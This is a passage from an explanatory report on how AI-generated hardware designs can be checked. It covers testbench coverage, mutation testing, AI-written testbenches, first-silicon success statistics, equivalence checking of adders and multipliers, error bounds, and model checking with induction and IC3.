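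Jin and colleagues then built a harder benchmark from real open-source circuits, including a processor, and wrote testbenches with 100% line coverage. The gap between testbench and formal results persisted for most models, but its size varied widely. GPT-4-Turbo passed the testbenches in 9.4% of attempts at single modules and the formal check in 4.4%, so more than half of the designs that passed the testbenches failed the formal check. GPT-4o scored 10.9% and 8.8%. The best model, o1-preview, scored 13.3% on both, but Jin and colleagues ran it only once per task because of its cost.

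These scores are out of date, because later AI systems have produced whole working systems, which no model in the study could do. The comparison between the two kinds of check is less dated, because it concerns the testbenches as well as the models. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make a testbench that runs every line any better at detecting the mistakes that remain.

### Planting faults to test the tests

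Engineers can measure how good their tests are by putting faults into a design on purpose, a method called mutation testing. They make many copies of the design with one small change in each, such as a swapped signal or an altered condition, then run the tests on every copy and count how many copies fail. Unlike coverage, the result depends on whether the testbench checks the design's outputs. A testbench that ran every line but checked no outputs would have 100% line coverage and catch none of the planted faults.

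Some changes don't affect the circuit's behavior. In the absolute-value example, replacing `x < 0` with `x <= 0` affects only zero, and minus zero is still zero, so no test could detect the change. The engineers have to find and exclude such copies, or the score will make the tests look worse than they are. Catching every planted fault also doesn't prove that the original was right, because tests could catch every change to that line and still never try −128.

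*Encarsia* (Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues, 2025) used planted faults to compare processor fuzzers. A processor fuzzer generates random programs, runs them on a simulated processor and compares the results with those of a trusted software simulator. To make the faults realistic, the team first studied 177 real bugs in open-source RISC-V processors and sorted them all into two types, mixed-up signals and broken conditions. In one real case, a designer of the Ibex processor used a partial result of an access check instead of the final one, which let programs reach protected debugging registers.

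The team then wrote software that makes similar changes automatically and used it to put faults into three processors. For each fault, a formal tool proved that some program could produce a visibly wrong result, so none of the faults were harmless. Two of the fuzzers, DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz, each found 41.67% of the faults, and a third, Cascade, found 40%.

DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz use coverage to decide which programs to try next. *Encarsia* reports that both fuzzers found exactly the same faults with this feedback switched off. The programs they started from made more difference. Cascade, which uses no coverage feedback, was also much faster. The researchers suspect that almost any program raises coverage because so much happens in parallel in a processor, which makes coverage a poor guide to where bugs are.

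Tests can cover faulty logic without detecting the fault, partly because the logic may not produce a wrong value, or the wrong value may be overwritten before it reaches a register or output that the checker compares. *HiFuzz* (2026), a later fuzzing project that reuses the Encarsia faults, therefore counts a fault as detected only if it changes behaviour visible to a program, so switching the faulty logic on and off is not enough.

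The experiment is good evidence against using these coverage measures to steer fuzzers. It is weaker evidence against functional coverage, where engineers choose the situations that matter, or against using coverage to find parts of a design that no test has reached. Some of the missed faults were in instructions that the fuzzers never generated, and a functional coverage list would have shown that those instructions were missing. Others needed special conditions inside the processor, such as a full buffer that made it discard a value. Encarsia says its results don't show that fuzzers are ineffective, since missing instructions are fairly easy to add.

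Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared the two in ordinary software, using eight fuzzers, 16 programs and more than 733,000 hours of processor time. The fuzzers typically found planted bugs sooner than accidental ones. If the same is true of hardware, a testbench that catches 90% of planted faults will catch fewer than 90% of real ones. Encarsia's faults copy the patterns of real bugs, which should narrow the difference. They are also unlikely to be easy to find, because the hardware fuzzers did so poorly on them.

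### Tests written by AI

In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of 604 participants reported using AI for verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated into their work. Writing tests, analysing coverage and debugging were among the leading uses.

Coverage is a convenient goal for such systems because a simulator can calculate it without human help. *LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to raise it. The model reads a design and its specification and writes a complete testbench. The simulator returns any error messages and the coverage achieved, which the model uses to revise the testbench. The training examples were mainly drafts with low coverage and the rewrites that improved them most.

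The finished 4-billion-parameter model passed 69.2% of the benchmark's tasks and reached 90.4% average coverage. A general-purpose model of the same size passed 28.4%, and the 30-billion-parameter teacher model passed 63.9%. The finished model is small enough to run many times on every new version of a design.

Zhang and colleagues divide automated verification into reaching more of the design and detecting bugs, and they say they worked only on the first. Their scores therefore don't show how many faults the testbenches would catch. The training teaches the model to make code run but not to check the results, so someone else has to supply a good reference model. *FIXME*, by Wan, Wong and colleagues, covers more of the verification process, with a benchmark of 747 tasks that include writing reference models and assertions as well as testbenches. With guidance from experts, their team of AI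 agents improved average functional coverage by 45.57%. Functional coverage is closer to what the customer wants than line coverage is, but it still measures the situations that tests reach rather than the bugs they catch. Planting faults in designs would test more directly whether AI-written testbenches can replace a careful engineer's.

### How often human teams get it right

Human design teams also send faulty chips to the factory, so AI-designed chips shouldn't be held to a standard of perfection. The surveys by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group are the longest record of how often a chip's first version is good enough for production. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, who leads the surveys, said that about 30% of projects had historically succeeded at the first attempt. The figure fell to 24% in the survey before the 2024 one and to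 14% in 2024, the lowest in more than twenty years of records. The figure reported in 2026 was 5%.

The size of the fall is less certain than the direction. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the organisers recruited participants from industry mailing lists until 2022, and from 2024 used a company that supplies survey participants. Some of the drop between 2022 and 2024 may therefore reflect a change in who answered. The drop from 2024 to 2026 does not have this problem, but the samples are small. The latest survey had 320 participants who worked on custom chips, and if all of them answered the question, 5% is 16 people.

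The 95% figure counts new versions made for any reason, so it isn't the failure rate of simulation, though Siemens EDA lists errors in logic and function as a major reason. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of new versions involve design errors caused by changes in the specification. Such a design would pass tests based on the old specification.

These results come from projects with a great deal of human checking. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary of the 2024 survey, the average project had more than 14 verification engineers at its peak and about 12 designers, who spent half their time on verification. Bugs are even more common in finished FPGA products. In Siemens EDA's *2024 Wilson Research Group FPGA functional verification trend report* (2024), 87% of projects reported that significant bugs had escaped into production, and the share rose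 again in 2026. FPGA teams can reconfigure their chips after delivery, so missed bugs are easier to fix and the teams have less reason to keep testing.

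## Proving that a new circuit matches a trusted one

Engineers who already have a circuit they trust can use equivalence checking to prove that a new circuit matches it on every input, whereas testing leaves nearly all inputs untried. They routinely run this kind of proof between RTL and netlist. Because nobody has to understand the new circuit, an unreadable design hinders this check less than it hinders any other check.

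### Searching for an input that separates two circuits

The checking software connects both circuits to the same inputs. It feeds each pair of corresponding outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and combines the results into one bit with an OR gate. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter. The two circuits are equivalent if the miter's output is always 0, as Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*.

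A satisfiability (SAT) solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that makes the output 1. If it finds one, the engineers have an example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the result "establishes equivalence for the gate encoding" (*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, 2026), meaning that the two circuits are equivalent as the formula describes them.

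The carry in one column of an adder is small enough to check by hand. The column has input bits a and b and an incoming carry c. The trusted formula gives a carry when at least two of the three are 1:

(a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c).

The new formula is the one fast adders use, in which a column either creates a carry or passes one on:

(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)).

| a | b | c | Trusted carry | New carry | Miter output |
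|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The miter's output is 0 in all eight rows, so the formulas are equivalent. If a designer had left "a AND b" out of the new formula, it would give 0 instead of 1 in the last two rows, and a solver would return one of those rows.

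A 64-bit adder has 128 input bits, so its table would have 2^128 rows. A machine that checked a billion rows per second would need about 10^22 years. But even the small example doesn't need eight rows, because two cases cover them all. If a and b are equal, both formulas give a, and if a and b differ, both give c.

SAT solvers find shortcuts of this kind automatically. The software first translates every gate into short rules. For instance, if z is the output of x AND y, then z can't be 1 while x is 0. It then adds the rule that the miter's output is 1. The solver guesses the value of some signal and follows the consequences through the other rules. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a rule against that combination, which can eliminate an enormous number of inputs at once. If the rules end up contradicting each other without any guesses, no input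 can make the circuits differ.

Engineers can therefore accept one of PrefixRL's strange adders without reading it, as long as the reference is correct. The reference can be the slow chain of 64 identical columns, which is easy to review.

### Matching points inside the circuits

Solvers often fail on a large miter when they treat it as one problem, so checking tools break it up using SAT sweeping. The tool simulates both circuits on random inputs and notes which internal signals agree on every input tried. A solver then tries to prove each pair equal, starting near the inputs, and the tool merges each proven pair into a single signal. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) explains that two circuits often have many equivalent internal signals, and that finding them makes the full proof much easier.

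Suppose one 64-bit adder uses the trusted carry formula in every column and another uses the new formula. Once the tool has proved that the carries out of the first column agree, it can treat them as one signal, so the proof for the second column is no harder than checking the eight-row table. Repeating this for each column lets the tool compare the adders with 64 small proofs instead of one proof about 2^128 input combinations.

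An adder that groups its columns differently has fewer matching points, but each bit of the sum still depends on the carry into its column, so even unusual adders are fairly easy to check. In *Automation of Polynomial Formal Verification using Large Language Models*, Müller, Qayyum and colleagues studied another method, which reduces each circuit to a standard diagram that is identical for equivalent circuits. They asked language models to write proofs that the work of building these diagrams grows only polynomially with the width of the adder, so that engineers know in advance that a check will finish. Nine of ten scripts from GPT-5 succeeded for all three types of adder studied.

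Other arithmetic circuits are harder to check. In an industrial circuit described by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, random simulation took under 0.1 seconds to find 113 pairs of signals that seemed to match. After the researchers removed repeated structures, 48 pairs remained. A leading SAT solver, given an hour per pair, failed on ten of them. These ten depended on only 28 to 32 input bits but contained many chained XOR gates, which are common in arithmetic and difficult for SAT solvers. A program that computed both signals for every combination of those inputs proved each pair in under two and a half minutes. It can't replace the solver, because the memory it needs doubles with every extra input, so the researchers built a tool that chooses between the two methods. On 50 industrial circuits, the tool proved 23 more than ABC, a widely used academic tool.

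### Multipliers

Multipliers are the standard hard case. A 64-bit multiplier forms 4,096 one-bit products, adds them in columns until two rows of bits remain, and sums those rows with an ordinary adder. Designers can add the 4,096 bits in many orders, and the partial sums from one order mostly don't appear in another, so a multiplier that uses a very different order has few internal points to match with the trusted one.

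In *ReVEAL*, Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how the reference circuit's structure affects checking time. They compared one optimised 64-bit multiplier with several references that all compute the same product. The check took 3 seconds when the reference had the same structure, and between 3 seconds and 85 minutes when it had a different final adder. When the reference added up the one-bit products in a different way, the check ran out of time.

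Algebraic methods avoid the second circuit altogether. They treat each bit as the number 0 or 1 and each gate as a formula, so that x AND y becomes xy, and x XOR y becomes x + y − 2xy. A half adder, which adds two bits a and b, outputs a carry ab and a sum bit a + b − 2ab. Since the carry counts double, the value of the output is

2ab + (a + b − 2ab) = a + b.

The terms in ab cancel, which proves that the circuit adds correctly for all inputs. For a multiplier, software starts with the output bits, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, and replaces each signal with the formula for the gate that produces it until only input bits remain. If the result is the product of the two input numbers, the multiplier is correct. The reference is just the definition of multiplication, so engineers have to take much less on trust.

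The formula can grow enormously before its terms cancel. For example, a half adder's carry and sum bit are never both 1, so any term that contains both is zero, but the software may keep multiplying it out for many steps. Tools can delete such terms early if they recognise the half adders and full adders (which add three bits) among the gates, but optimisation often disguises these adders. In one family of multipliers in *BoolE* (2025), ABC recognised some full adders exactly before optimisation but none afterwards.

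Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, compared four algebraic tools on 310 different 64-bit multipliers. They repeated the test after optimising the circuits with each of two standard scripts, resyn3 and dc2. Each tool had up to 10,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory for each multiplier.

| Tool | Proved before optimisation | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
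| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

Arisca proved all the original circuits correct, but 88 of the 310 remained unproved after dc2. The scripts only tried to make the circuits smaller, as any synthesis tool does. An AI that searches freely for unusual multipliers could easily produce harder cases. A proof usually fails because the tool runs out of time or memory, which does not show whether the circuit is wrong. However, bugs in RevSCA-2.0 caused it to report some correct multipliers as faulty.

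ReVEAL does better on optimised circuits by guessing which standard architecture the multiplier had before optimisation. A neural network makes this guess from parts of the netlist. The tool then takes a multiplier of that type from a library of multipliers it has already proved correct, and a SAT-based checker compares the two circuits. ReVEAL solved 255 of 256 cases with 64 and 128 bits, while the best algebraic tool in that comparison solved 191. A wrong guess wastes time but can't make a faulty circuit pass, because the proof doesn't depend on the neural network. The SAT solver can also write out its proof for a separate program to check.

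ReVEAL's weakness is its library, which would have no close match for a multiplier with a truly new architecture. The library has one reference for each of the 64 architectures tested at a given width, and the test circuits came from the same generators and optimisation scripts as the training circuits.

Engineers can prove equivalence much more easily if they check a design before optimisation hides its structure. *Verified Implementation of an Efficient Term-Rewriting Algorithm for Multiplier Verification on ACL2* (2022) reports proofs for 1024-by-1024-bit multipliers within minutes, as long as the adders inside are still separate modules in the code. A team could require an AI to supply such a version first, then run an equivalence check after each small optimisation, while most internal points still match. This would not work for a system that delivers only the final netlist.

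### Dividers and floating-point units

In a correct division, the dividend equals the quotient times the divisor plus the remainder, and the remainder is smaller than the divisor. Without the second condition, 7 divided by 2 could be 2 with remainder 3, because 7 = 2 × 2 + 3. That condition is an inequality, which is awkward for algebraic methods that work with equations.

Even so, *Divider verification using symbolic computer algebra and ddco* (2023) extends them to dividers of up to 512 bits, whereas an earlier method that needed the design's hierarchy had reached only 21 bits. *Formal Verification of Divider Circuits by Hardware Reduction* (2023) uses a simpler method that also needs no reference design. The method attaches a circuit for the inverse operation to the divider and runs synthesis software on the pair. If the divider is correct, the two circuits cancel out and the software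 reduces them to plain wires.

Floating-point division also has to handle exponents, rounding and special values such as infinity. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by Intel's Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes a proof for the Pentium 4, the successor to chips with the famous division bug. It combined automatic checks of low-level steps with a larger proof that people guided by hand. In 2023, engineers reported a proof for a double-precision divider that took 7 hours and 30 minutes of computing after they had split the problem into smaller parts. That is a short time for covering every pair of 64-bit numbers, but it excludes the engineers' work to find a good split, which probably took far longer. They may have to repeat some of that work if an AI later restructures the divider.

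Floating-point addition is much easier. In *Efficient and exhaustive floating point verification using sequential equivalence checking*, Pouarz and Agrawal (2017) report that simulating every pair of 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 150 days of processor time. At the same speed, the 32-bit pairs that Verkor's adder accepts would take about 1.8 billion years. Pouarz and Agrawal sorted the possible values of each number into three groups, which gave nine cases for a pair: ordinary numbers, very small ones with a special encoding, and special values such as zero and infinity. A formal tool proved double-precision addition correct for all nine cases in a few hours. A similar proof should be feasible for Verkor's adder, and would give a customer far stronger evidence than its 918,000 passing tests.

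### When the timing changes

Most circuits have memory, which a basic equivalence check handles by pairing each flip-flop in one circuit with a flip-flop in the other. The tool then only has to compare the logic between flip-flops. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) notes that early tools required this pairing. The pairing fails when a designer moves logic across a register or pipelines a slow calculation by spreading it over several clock cycles.

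Sequential equivalence checking compares the outputs over time instead. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) describes a version in which both circuits start in the same state and receive the same sequence of inputs, and the tool must prove that the miter's output is 0 in every clock cycle. For a pipelined circuit, engineers can allow a fixed delay, for example by requiring the reference's result from cycle 1 to match the new design's result from cycle 4.

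Proving a match can be much harder for circuits with memory, because their inputs may go on forever. For example, two counters might both run from zero to nine, but one stores the count as a binary number in four flip-flops, while the other uses ten flip-flops with exactly one on at a time. Their outputs are the same, but their flip-flops don't correspond. The tool has to work out which states of the two counters can occur together, or it may report a difference that starts from an impossible combination.

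Simple arithmetic pipelines avoid most of this trouble. If each result depends on only one set of inputs and appears after a fixed number of cycles, the tool can copy the logic once for each cycle and check the copies together as one circuit without memory.

### Checking RTL against a C program

The trusted reference can also be a program. Chip companies often model the intended behaviour in C, and commercial tools from Synopsys and Cadence can compare RTL with that model. *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model* (Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues, 2016) describes doing this in two steps for a commercial Arm floating-point unit. One tool compared a high-level C reference with a lower-level C model of the design, and another compared that lower-level model with the RTL.

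A C program and heavily optimised RTL tend to have few internal values in common. Intel's *Achieving End-to-End Formal Verification* describes checking large floating-point circuits that compute sums of products. The tool could not settle whether the double-precision multiplication was correct until engineers divided the proof into four steps. They also looked for looser relations between the two versions, such as a product in the RTL that equals the one in C shifted by some number of places. Finding these relations takes a good understanding of the design, so the hardest equivalence proofs still require some of the work that the method was supposed to avoid. An AI that wrote the RTL might be able to suggest the relations, and a wrong suggestion would do no harm if the tool had to prove each one before using it.

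*FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds equivalence checking into the design process. The system takes a C model and a written specification, and splits the C model into functions. For each function, a language model writes RTL and the code that sets up the comparison. An equivalence checker then either proves that the RTL matches the C function or returns an input on which they differ, which the language model uses to repair the RTL. The system starts with the smallest functions and builds larger modules from parts it has already proved.

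The researchers tested it on 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and on HiFloat8, an 8-bit number format for Huawei's AI chips. They ran each of 23 modules 20 times with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The share of first attempts that passed ranged from 5% to 95%. With up to 20 rounds of repair, 20 of the modules passed in at least 95% of runs. Pipelining remained difficult. The pipelined HiFloat8 adder passed in 70% of runs, compared with 100% for the unpipelined version.

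Much of the success came from the examples of wrong inputs. When the researchers withheld them for one module, its final success rate fell from 95% to 55%. Splitting up the design also helped. A version of the system that had to repair the whole 16-bit adder (about 1,100 lines of RTL in the normal version) at once never produced a correct one.

FormalRTL also fails more safely than a system that relies on tests, because it rejects any design that fails the equivalence check. But the results cover only arithmetic blocks, and the RTL was slower and larger than engineers' versions. The HiFloat8 multiplier took 37% more area and had 85% more delay. Equivalence checking could help close that gap, since a slow but proven design can serve as the reference for faster ones.

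### References that are wrong or missing

A circuit proved equivalent to a faulty reference has the same faults. Checking against a C model "works very well but of course depends on a trusted reference", according to the trade site SemiWiki. Li, Zhao and colleagues wrote their HiFloat8 models by hand, so if a model rounds a number wrongly, RTL that makes the same error will pass the check. Zheng and colleagues point out more broadly that a design can satisfy a tool without doing what its engineers intended.

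A reference can be much simpler than the design because it doesn't have to be fast or small. Engineers can therefore write it directly from the specification and review it closely. *Automatic Formal Verification of Fused-Multiply-Add FPUs* (Jacobi, Weber and colleagues) used a simple model of this kind to check IBM circuits that multiply and add in one operation. The check included rare cases that the floating-point standard defines.

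For a new architecture, there may be nothing to compare with. Everyone agrees on what an adder should do, but no trusted circuit existed for the packet-summing feature in Verkor's network switch. A RISC-V processor can be partly checked against the simulator Spike, which defines the result of each instruction but not how many clock cycles the instruction should take or what the processor's pipeline should contain along the way. A reference that also covered those details might be nearly as complicated as the processor, and engineers would then have to review the reference.

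### Error bounds for approximate arithmetic

An equality check would reject Verkor's accelerator, VerTQ, at once because of its lower-precision arithmetic. What engineers want to know is whether the error always stays small enough. If h(x) is the hardware's result for input x, r(x) is the reference's result and ε is the largest error they will accept, they need a proof that

|h(x) − r(x)| ≤ ε for every allowed x.

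For a small circuit, engineers can adapt the miter by adding logic that subtracts one result from the other. A SAT solver then looks for an input that makes the results differ by more than a tolerance ε. If ε is 0.001, for example, the check would accept 0.333 in place of 0.3333 but not 0.33.

Larger calculations call for mathematical analysis of the rounding errors. *Formally verifying a floating-point division routine with Gappa* (Tatham, 2025) describes such an analysis for Arm software that divides double-precision numbers. Gappa is a program that proves bounds on numerical error. Arm's first post on the project reports that the work uncovered a bug in the original routine. After Gappa produced a plausible bound, Tatham still had to check by testing that the description given to Gappa matched the machine code. A proven error bound for hardware would need a similar check that the analysis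 matches the RTL.

Engineers can prove error bounds for separate arithmetic units, and a bound on VerTQ's exponential unit could have exposed the faulty formula that Design Conductor found by tracing differences in the output. Bounds for the whole accelerator would be less useful. If a circuit adds 1,000 numbers that are each wrong by at most ε, the sum can be wrong by as much as 1,000ε, although the errors usually partly cancel. Over the 36 layers of a language model, a guaranteed bound would probably become too loose to be useful. Customers also care less about the size of these errors than about whether the model still gives good answers. Nobody has a formula for that, so engineers have to test it.

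## Proving properties over every reachable state

Engineers can prove useful facts about a design even without a trusted circuit to compare it with. In model checking, they write properties, which are conditions that must always hold, and a tool tries to prove each one for every state the design can reach. For the packet-summing feature in Verkor's network switch, one property might be that two adding units never send out totals at the same time.

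### States, transitions and assertions

A model checker works from a circuit's initial states and its transition relation. The initial states are the ones the circuit can be in just after a reset. The transition relation lists, for each state, the states that can follow it one clock cycle later. A state may have several possible next states because the next state also depends on the inputs. A state is reachable if some sequence of inputs leads to it from an initial state, and a safety property is a condition that must be true in every reachable state.

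A three-bit counter that wraps from 5 to 0 is small enough to check by hand:

`if (rst || count == 5) count <= 0; else count <= count + 1;`

| Count now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one cycle later | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The counter starts at 0, so it only reaches the values 0 to 5. Its three flip-flops could also hold 6 or 7, in which case the code would take 6 to 7, and 7 to 0 because 8 doesn't fit in three bits. The property to prove is that the count is never 7.

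Engineers usually write properties as SystemVerilog assertions, which can also describe behaviour over time. This one is adapted from an example by Reddi and Tschand:

`assert property (@(posedge clk) disable iff (rst) req |-> ##[1:16] resp);`

The assertion means that at every rising edge of the clock, unless the reset is on, a request must be followed by a response 1 to 16 cycles later. A tool can turn this into a condition on single states by adding a few flip-flops that record recent requests. The 16-cycle limit makes the assertion a safety property. If it only required a response eventually, no finite run could violate it, because the response might still come.

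### Searching a fixed number of cycles

Bounded model checking looks for a violation within a set number of cycles after reset. The tool makes a copy of the circuit's logic for each cycle and feeds the state from each copy into the next. Let I describe the initial states, T the transition relation and P the property. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, a SAT solver looks for states that satisfy

I(s₀) AND T(s₀, s₁) AND … AND T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) AND NOT P(sₖ).

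A solution shows a real bug, which engineers can replay in simulation. If no solution exists up to k cycles, the property holds for those k cycles.

Five cycles are enough to visit every reachable state of the small counter, but engineers rarely know how many a real design needs. A proof for the first 100 cycles covers a tenth of a microsecond of a 1-gigahertz chip's operation. It does not rule out a fault that first appears when a 32-bit timer overflows, after 2^32 cycles or about 4.3 seconds. Checking that far would take more than four billion copies of the logic, one per cycle.

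### Induction

Induction can prove that a property holds for unlimited time. The tool checks that every initial state satisfies the property, and that any state satisfying it can lead only to states that also satisfy it.

"The count is never 7" passes the first check because the counter starts at 0. It fails the second because the state 6 satisfies the property and its successor is 7, so the tool reports 6 as a counterexample to induction. This is a false alarm, since the counter never reaches 6, but the check covers every state that satisfies the property, including those the circuit can't reach.

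The engineer can fix this with a stronger condition, "the count is at most 5". It holds at the start. Each cycle preserves it, because counts from 0 to 4 increase by one and 5 returns to 0. It also implies that the count isn't 7. A condition that passes the first two checks is an inductive invariant, and the third check shows that the invariant implies the property. Together, the three checks prove the property for every cycle, although none of them involves more than one cycle.

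Another option is k-induction, in which the tool assumes that the property has held for k cycles in a row. Two cycles are enough for this counter, because no state leads to 6, so no two allowed states in a row can lead to 7. But if the counter had an input that paused it, it could wait at 6 for any number of cycles before moving to 7, and a larger k would not help. Ding, Bai and colleagues call this a spurious loop in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions* (2026). A tool can rule out such loops by forbidding repeated states, but the check takes more computation as k grows. The invariant "at most 5" works unchanged for the pausing counter.

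### How IC3 finds invariants

The IC3 algorithm, also known as property-directed reachability, looks for an invariant automatically. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how it keeps a series of sets of states. Set 0 contains only the initial states. Set 1 contains every state the circuit can reach within one cycle, set 2 every state within two, and so on, but these sets may also contain states the circuit can't reach. IC3 gradually removes those.

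The tool searches the newest set for a state that violates the property, then traces backwards through the earlier sets for states that could lead to it. If it reaches an initial state, it has found a real bug. For the counter, the tool traces back from 7 to 6 and stops because nothing leads to 6, so it can remove 6.

Removing states one at a time would take far too long in a real design, so IC3 looks for a simple rule, called a lemma, that removes many at once. For example, 6 is 110 in binary and 7 is 111, so the lemma "the first two bits are not both 1" removes both and is equivalent to "at most 5". IC3 finishes when two neighbouring sets become identical. That set contains the initial states, no transition leaves it, and no state in it violates the property, so it describes an invariant.

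The choice of lemma matters a lot. "The first bit is 0" would also rule out 6, and it holds for the first three cycles, but it fails when the count reaches 4, so the tool would have to find another lemma.

Most IC3 tools build lemmas from single bits, which makes some simple facts very hard to express. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds three numbers in two different orders. One half stores a + b and c in two registers and adds them in the next cycle, while the other half does the same with a + c and b. To prove that the two results always match, the tool needs the invariant that the first pair of registers has the same sum as the second. A person sees this at once, but the number of bit-level lemmas needed to express it grows exponentially with the width of the numbers, because each bit of a sum depends on all the carries below it.

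A model checker may therefore prove the property, find a counterexample that starts from reset, or reach its time or memory limit without an answer. The last outcome is common for difficult properties, and the tool then usually reports how many cycles it has checked. Su and colleagues note that 46 problems in the 2025 hardware model checking competition were not solved by any tool entered, and Ding and colleagues write that some properties remain unresolved even after months of computing.

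### Making large designs manageable

Engineers often simplify a design for the tool by abstraction. They replace part of the circuit with a looser version that can do everything the original part can, and possibly more. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of proving that a small processor executes its ADD instruction correctly. The subtraction logic doesn't matter for this property, so its output can be allowed to take any value. If the property holds for the looser circuit, it also holds for the real one, because the tool has covered everything the real circuit can do.

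A counterexample in the looser circuit is less conclusive than a proof, since it may depend on behavior the original circuit doesn't have. If so, the tool has to restore some detail and try again. In NeuroAbs, a language model suggests which logic to loosen, and a solver checks that the new version still allows everything the original did.

Engineers also split a design where its blocks connect and prove properties of each block separately. A block on its own could receive any inputs, including ones its neighbours never send, and these would produce false alarms. To exclude them, engineers give the tool assumptions about the block's inputs.

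A wrong assumption can hide a bug. Suppose another block can load a number into the three-bit counter. An engineer who wants to prove that the count is never 7 might assume that the loaded number is at most 5, and the proof would succeed. If the other block sometimes sends 6, the chip will still reach 7, because the proof is valid only under an assumption that this chip violates. Contradictory assumptions are even worse because no input can satisfy them, so the tool has no cases to check and can prove any property.

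The best protection is to turn each assumption into an assertion about the block that supplies the input, and prove it there. When that is too hard, engineers can at least check the assumption in simulation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that Intel used software to translate every assumption into a checker that ran during simulations of the full chip. The engineers had to refine many assumptions as a result.

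### What companies have proved about processors

The Core i7 project is one of the most ambitious published uses of formal verification on a commercial processor. It covered the execution cluster, which carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 internal instructions. Kaivola and colleagues say the RTL for such a cluster usually has a few hundred thousand lines. Most of the proofs used symbolic simulation, which *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) describes as ordinary simulation extended with symbols that stand for sets of values. People wrote the invariants by hand where the control logic contained too much feedback for symbolic simulation to work directly.

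The work took about twenty person-years, and the team was about as large as a normal testing team for such a cluster, or slightly larger. Intel still used simulation for early checks, some stress tests and the full chip, but it stopped testing the cluster against coverage targets.

Three bugs in the cluster's behaviour still reached the first chips, fewer than in any other cluster, and none resulted from a false proof. One escaped because the formal specification left open a condition that it should have specified. Another was in logic that the team had not yet verified at tape-out. In the third, the cluster followed its agreed protocol with the memory system, but the protocol was wrong. Full-chip simulation also caught two problems that the proofs had missed. By 2021, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation*, formal verification of execution engines had been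 standard in nearly all Intel Core projects for two decades.

Arm chose a method that covers more of the processor but proves less about it. *End-to-End Verification of ARM Processors with ISA-Formal* (Reid, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes checking each class of instruction separately. For one form of ADD, the assertion requires that when the instruction finishes, the destination register holds the sum of the two source registers' earlier values. A tool generates these assertions from Arm's own architecture manuals, one of which runs to more than 2,500 pages. For each new processor, engineers then only have to write the code that locates the register values inside it.

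The tool can put any instructions before the one it checks, so it finds bugs that depend on unusual sequences. In one unreleased processor, an instruction could read its input from the wrong place if it came after a conditional instruction whose condition was false. The shortest program that showed the fault had five instructions, which had to be aligned correctly in the processor's two pipelines. Another bug made the processor merge two neighbouring instructions when it shouldn't have. Arm had tests to check that the processor merged instructions when it should, but tests are poorly suited to showing that it never merges them at other times.

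Arm applied ISA-Formal to eight processors and in each one found bugs that would have been hard to find by simulation. But the method uses bounded model checking, so it covers only a limited number of instructions after reset. *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs*, a note on the project, explains that the team ran its tool in a mode that doesn't look for invariants and so "cannot hope to prove absence of bugs".

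ISA-Formal also left out exceptions, instruction fetch and memory management. Parts like these can contain many bugs. In Tech Design Forum's *Arm Cortex-A processor team focuses on formal*, an Arm engineer says that nearly two-thirds of the bugs the team had tracked since the end of 2015 were in memory systems, with instruction fetch a distant second.

RISC-V Formal is a similar public set of checks for RISC-V processors. YosysHQ's *Examples of bugs found by RISC-V Formal* describes a processor that could start a division, be reset, and then return the old result for the next division. Few testers would think to try this sequence. Engineers could run the same checks on an AI-designed core such as VerCore. Passing them would be stronger evidence that the core is correct than matching the simulator Spike on test programs.

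Proofs without a limit on the number of cycles are more realistic for small processors. Melham (2024), in *End to End Formal Verification of the CHERIoT-ibex Processor*, presents an Oxford project to verify a 32-bit microcontroller with extra memory protection. The project's stated standard is "Full proofs, not bounded." For large commercial processors, published results are mostly full proofs for some parts, bounded checks for others, and simulation for the whole.

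### Invariants suggested by AI

Unbounded proofs are rare partly because engineers lack the invariants they need. Finding invariants requires understanding how the design is meant to work, and Ding and colleagues say it can take experienced engineers months. Language models can read the RTL and suggest invariants much faster.

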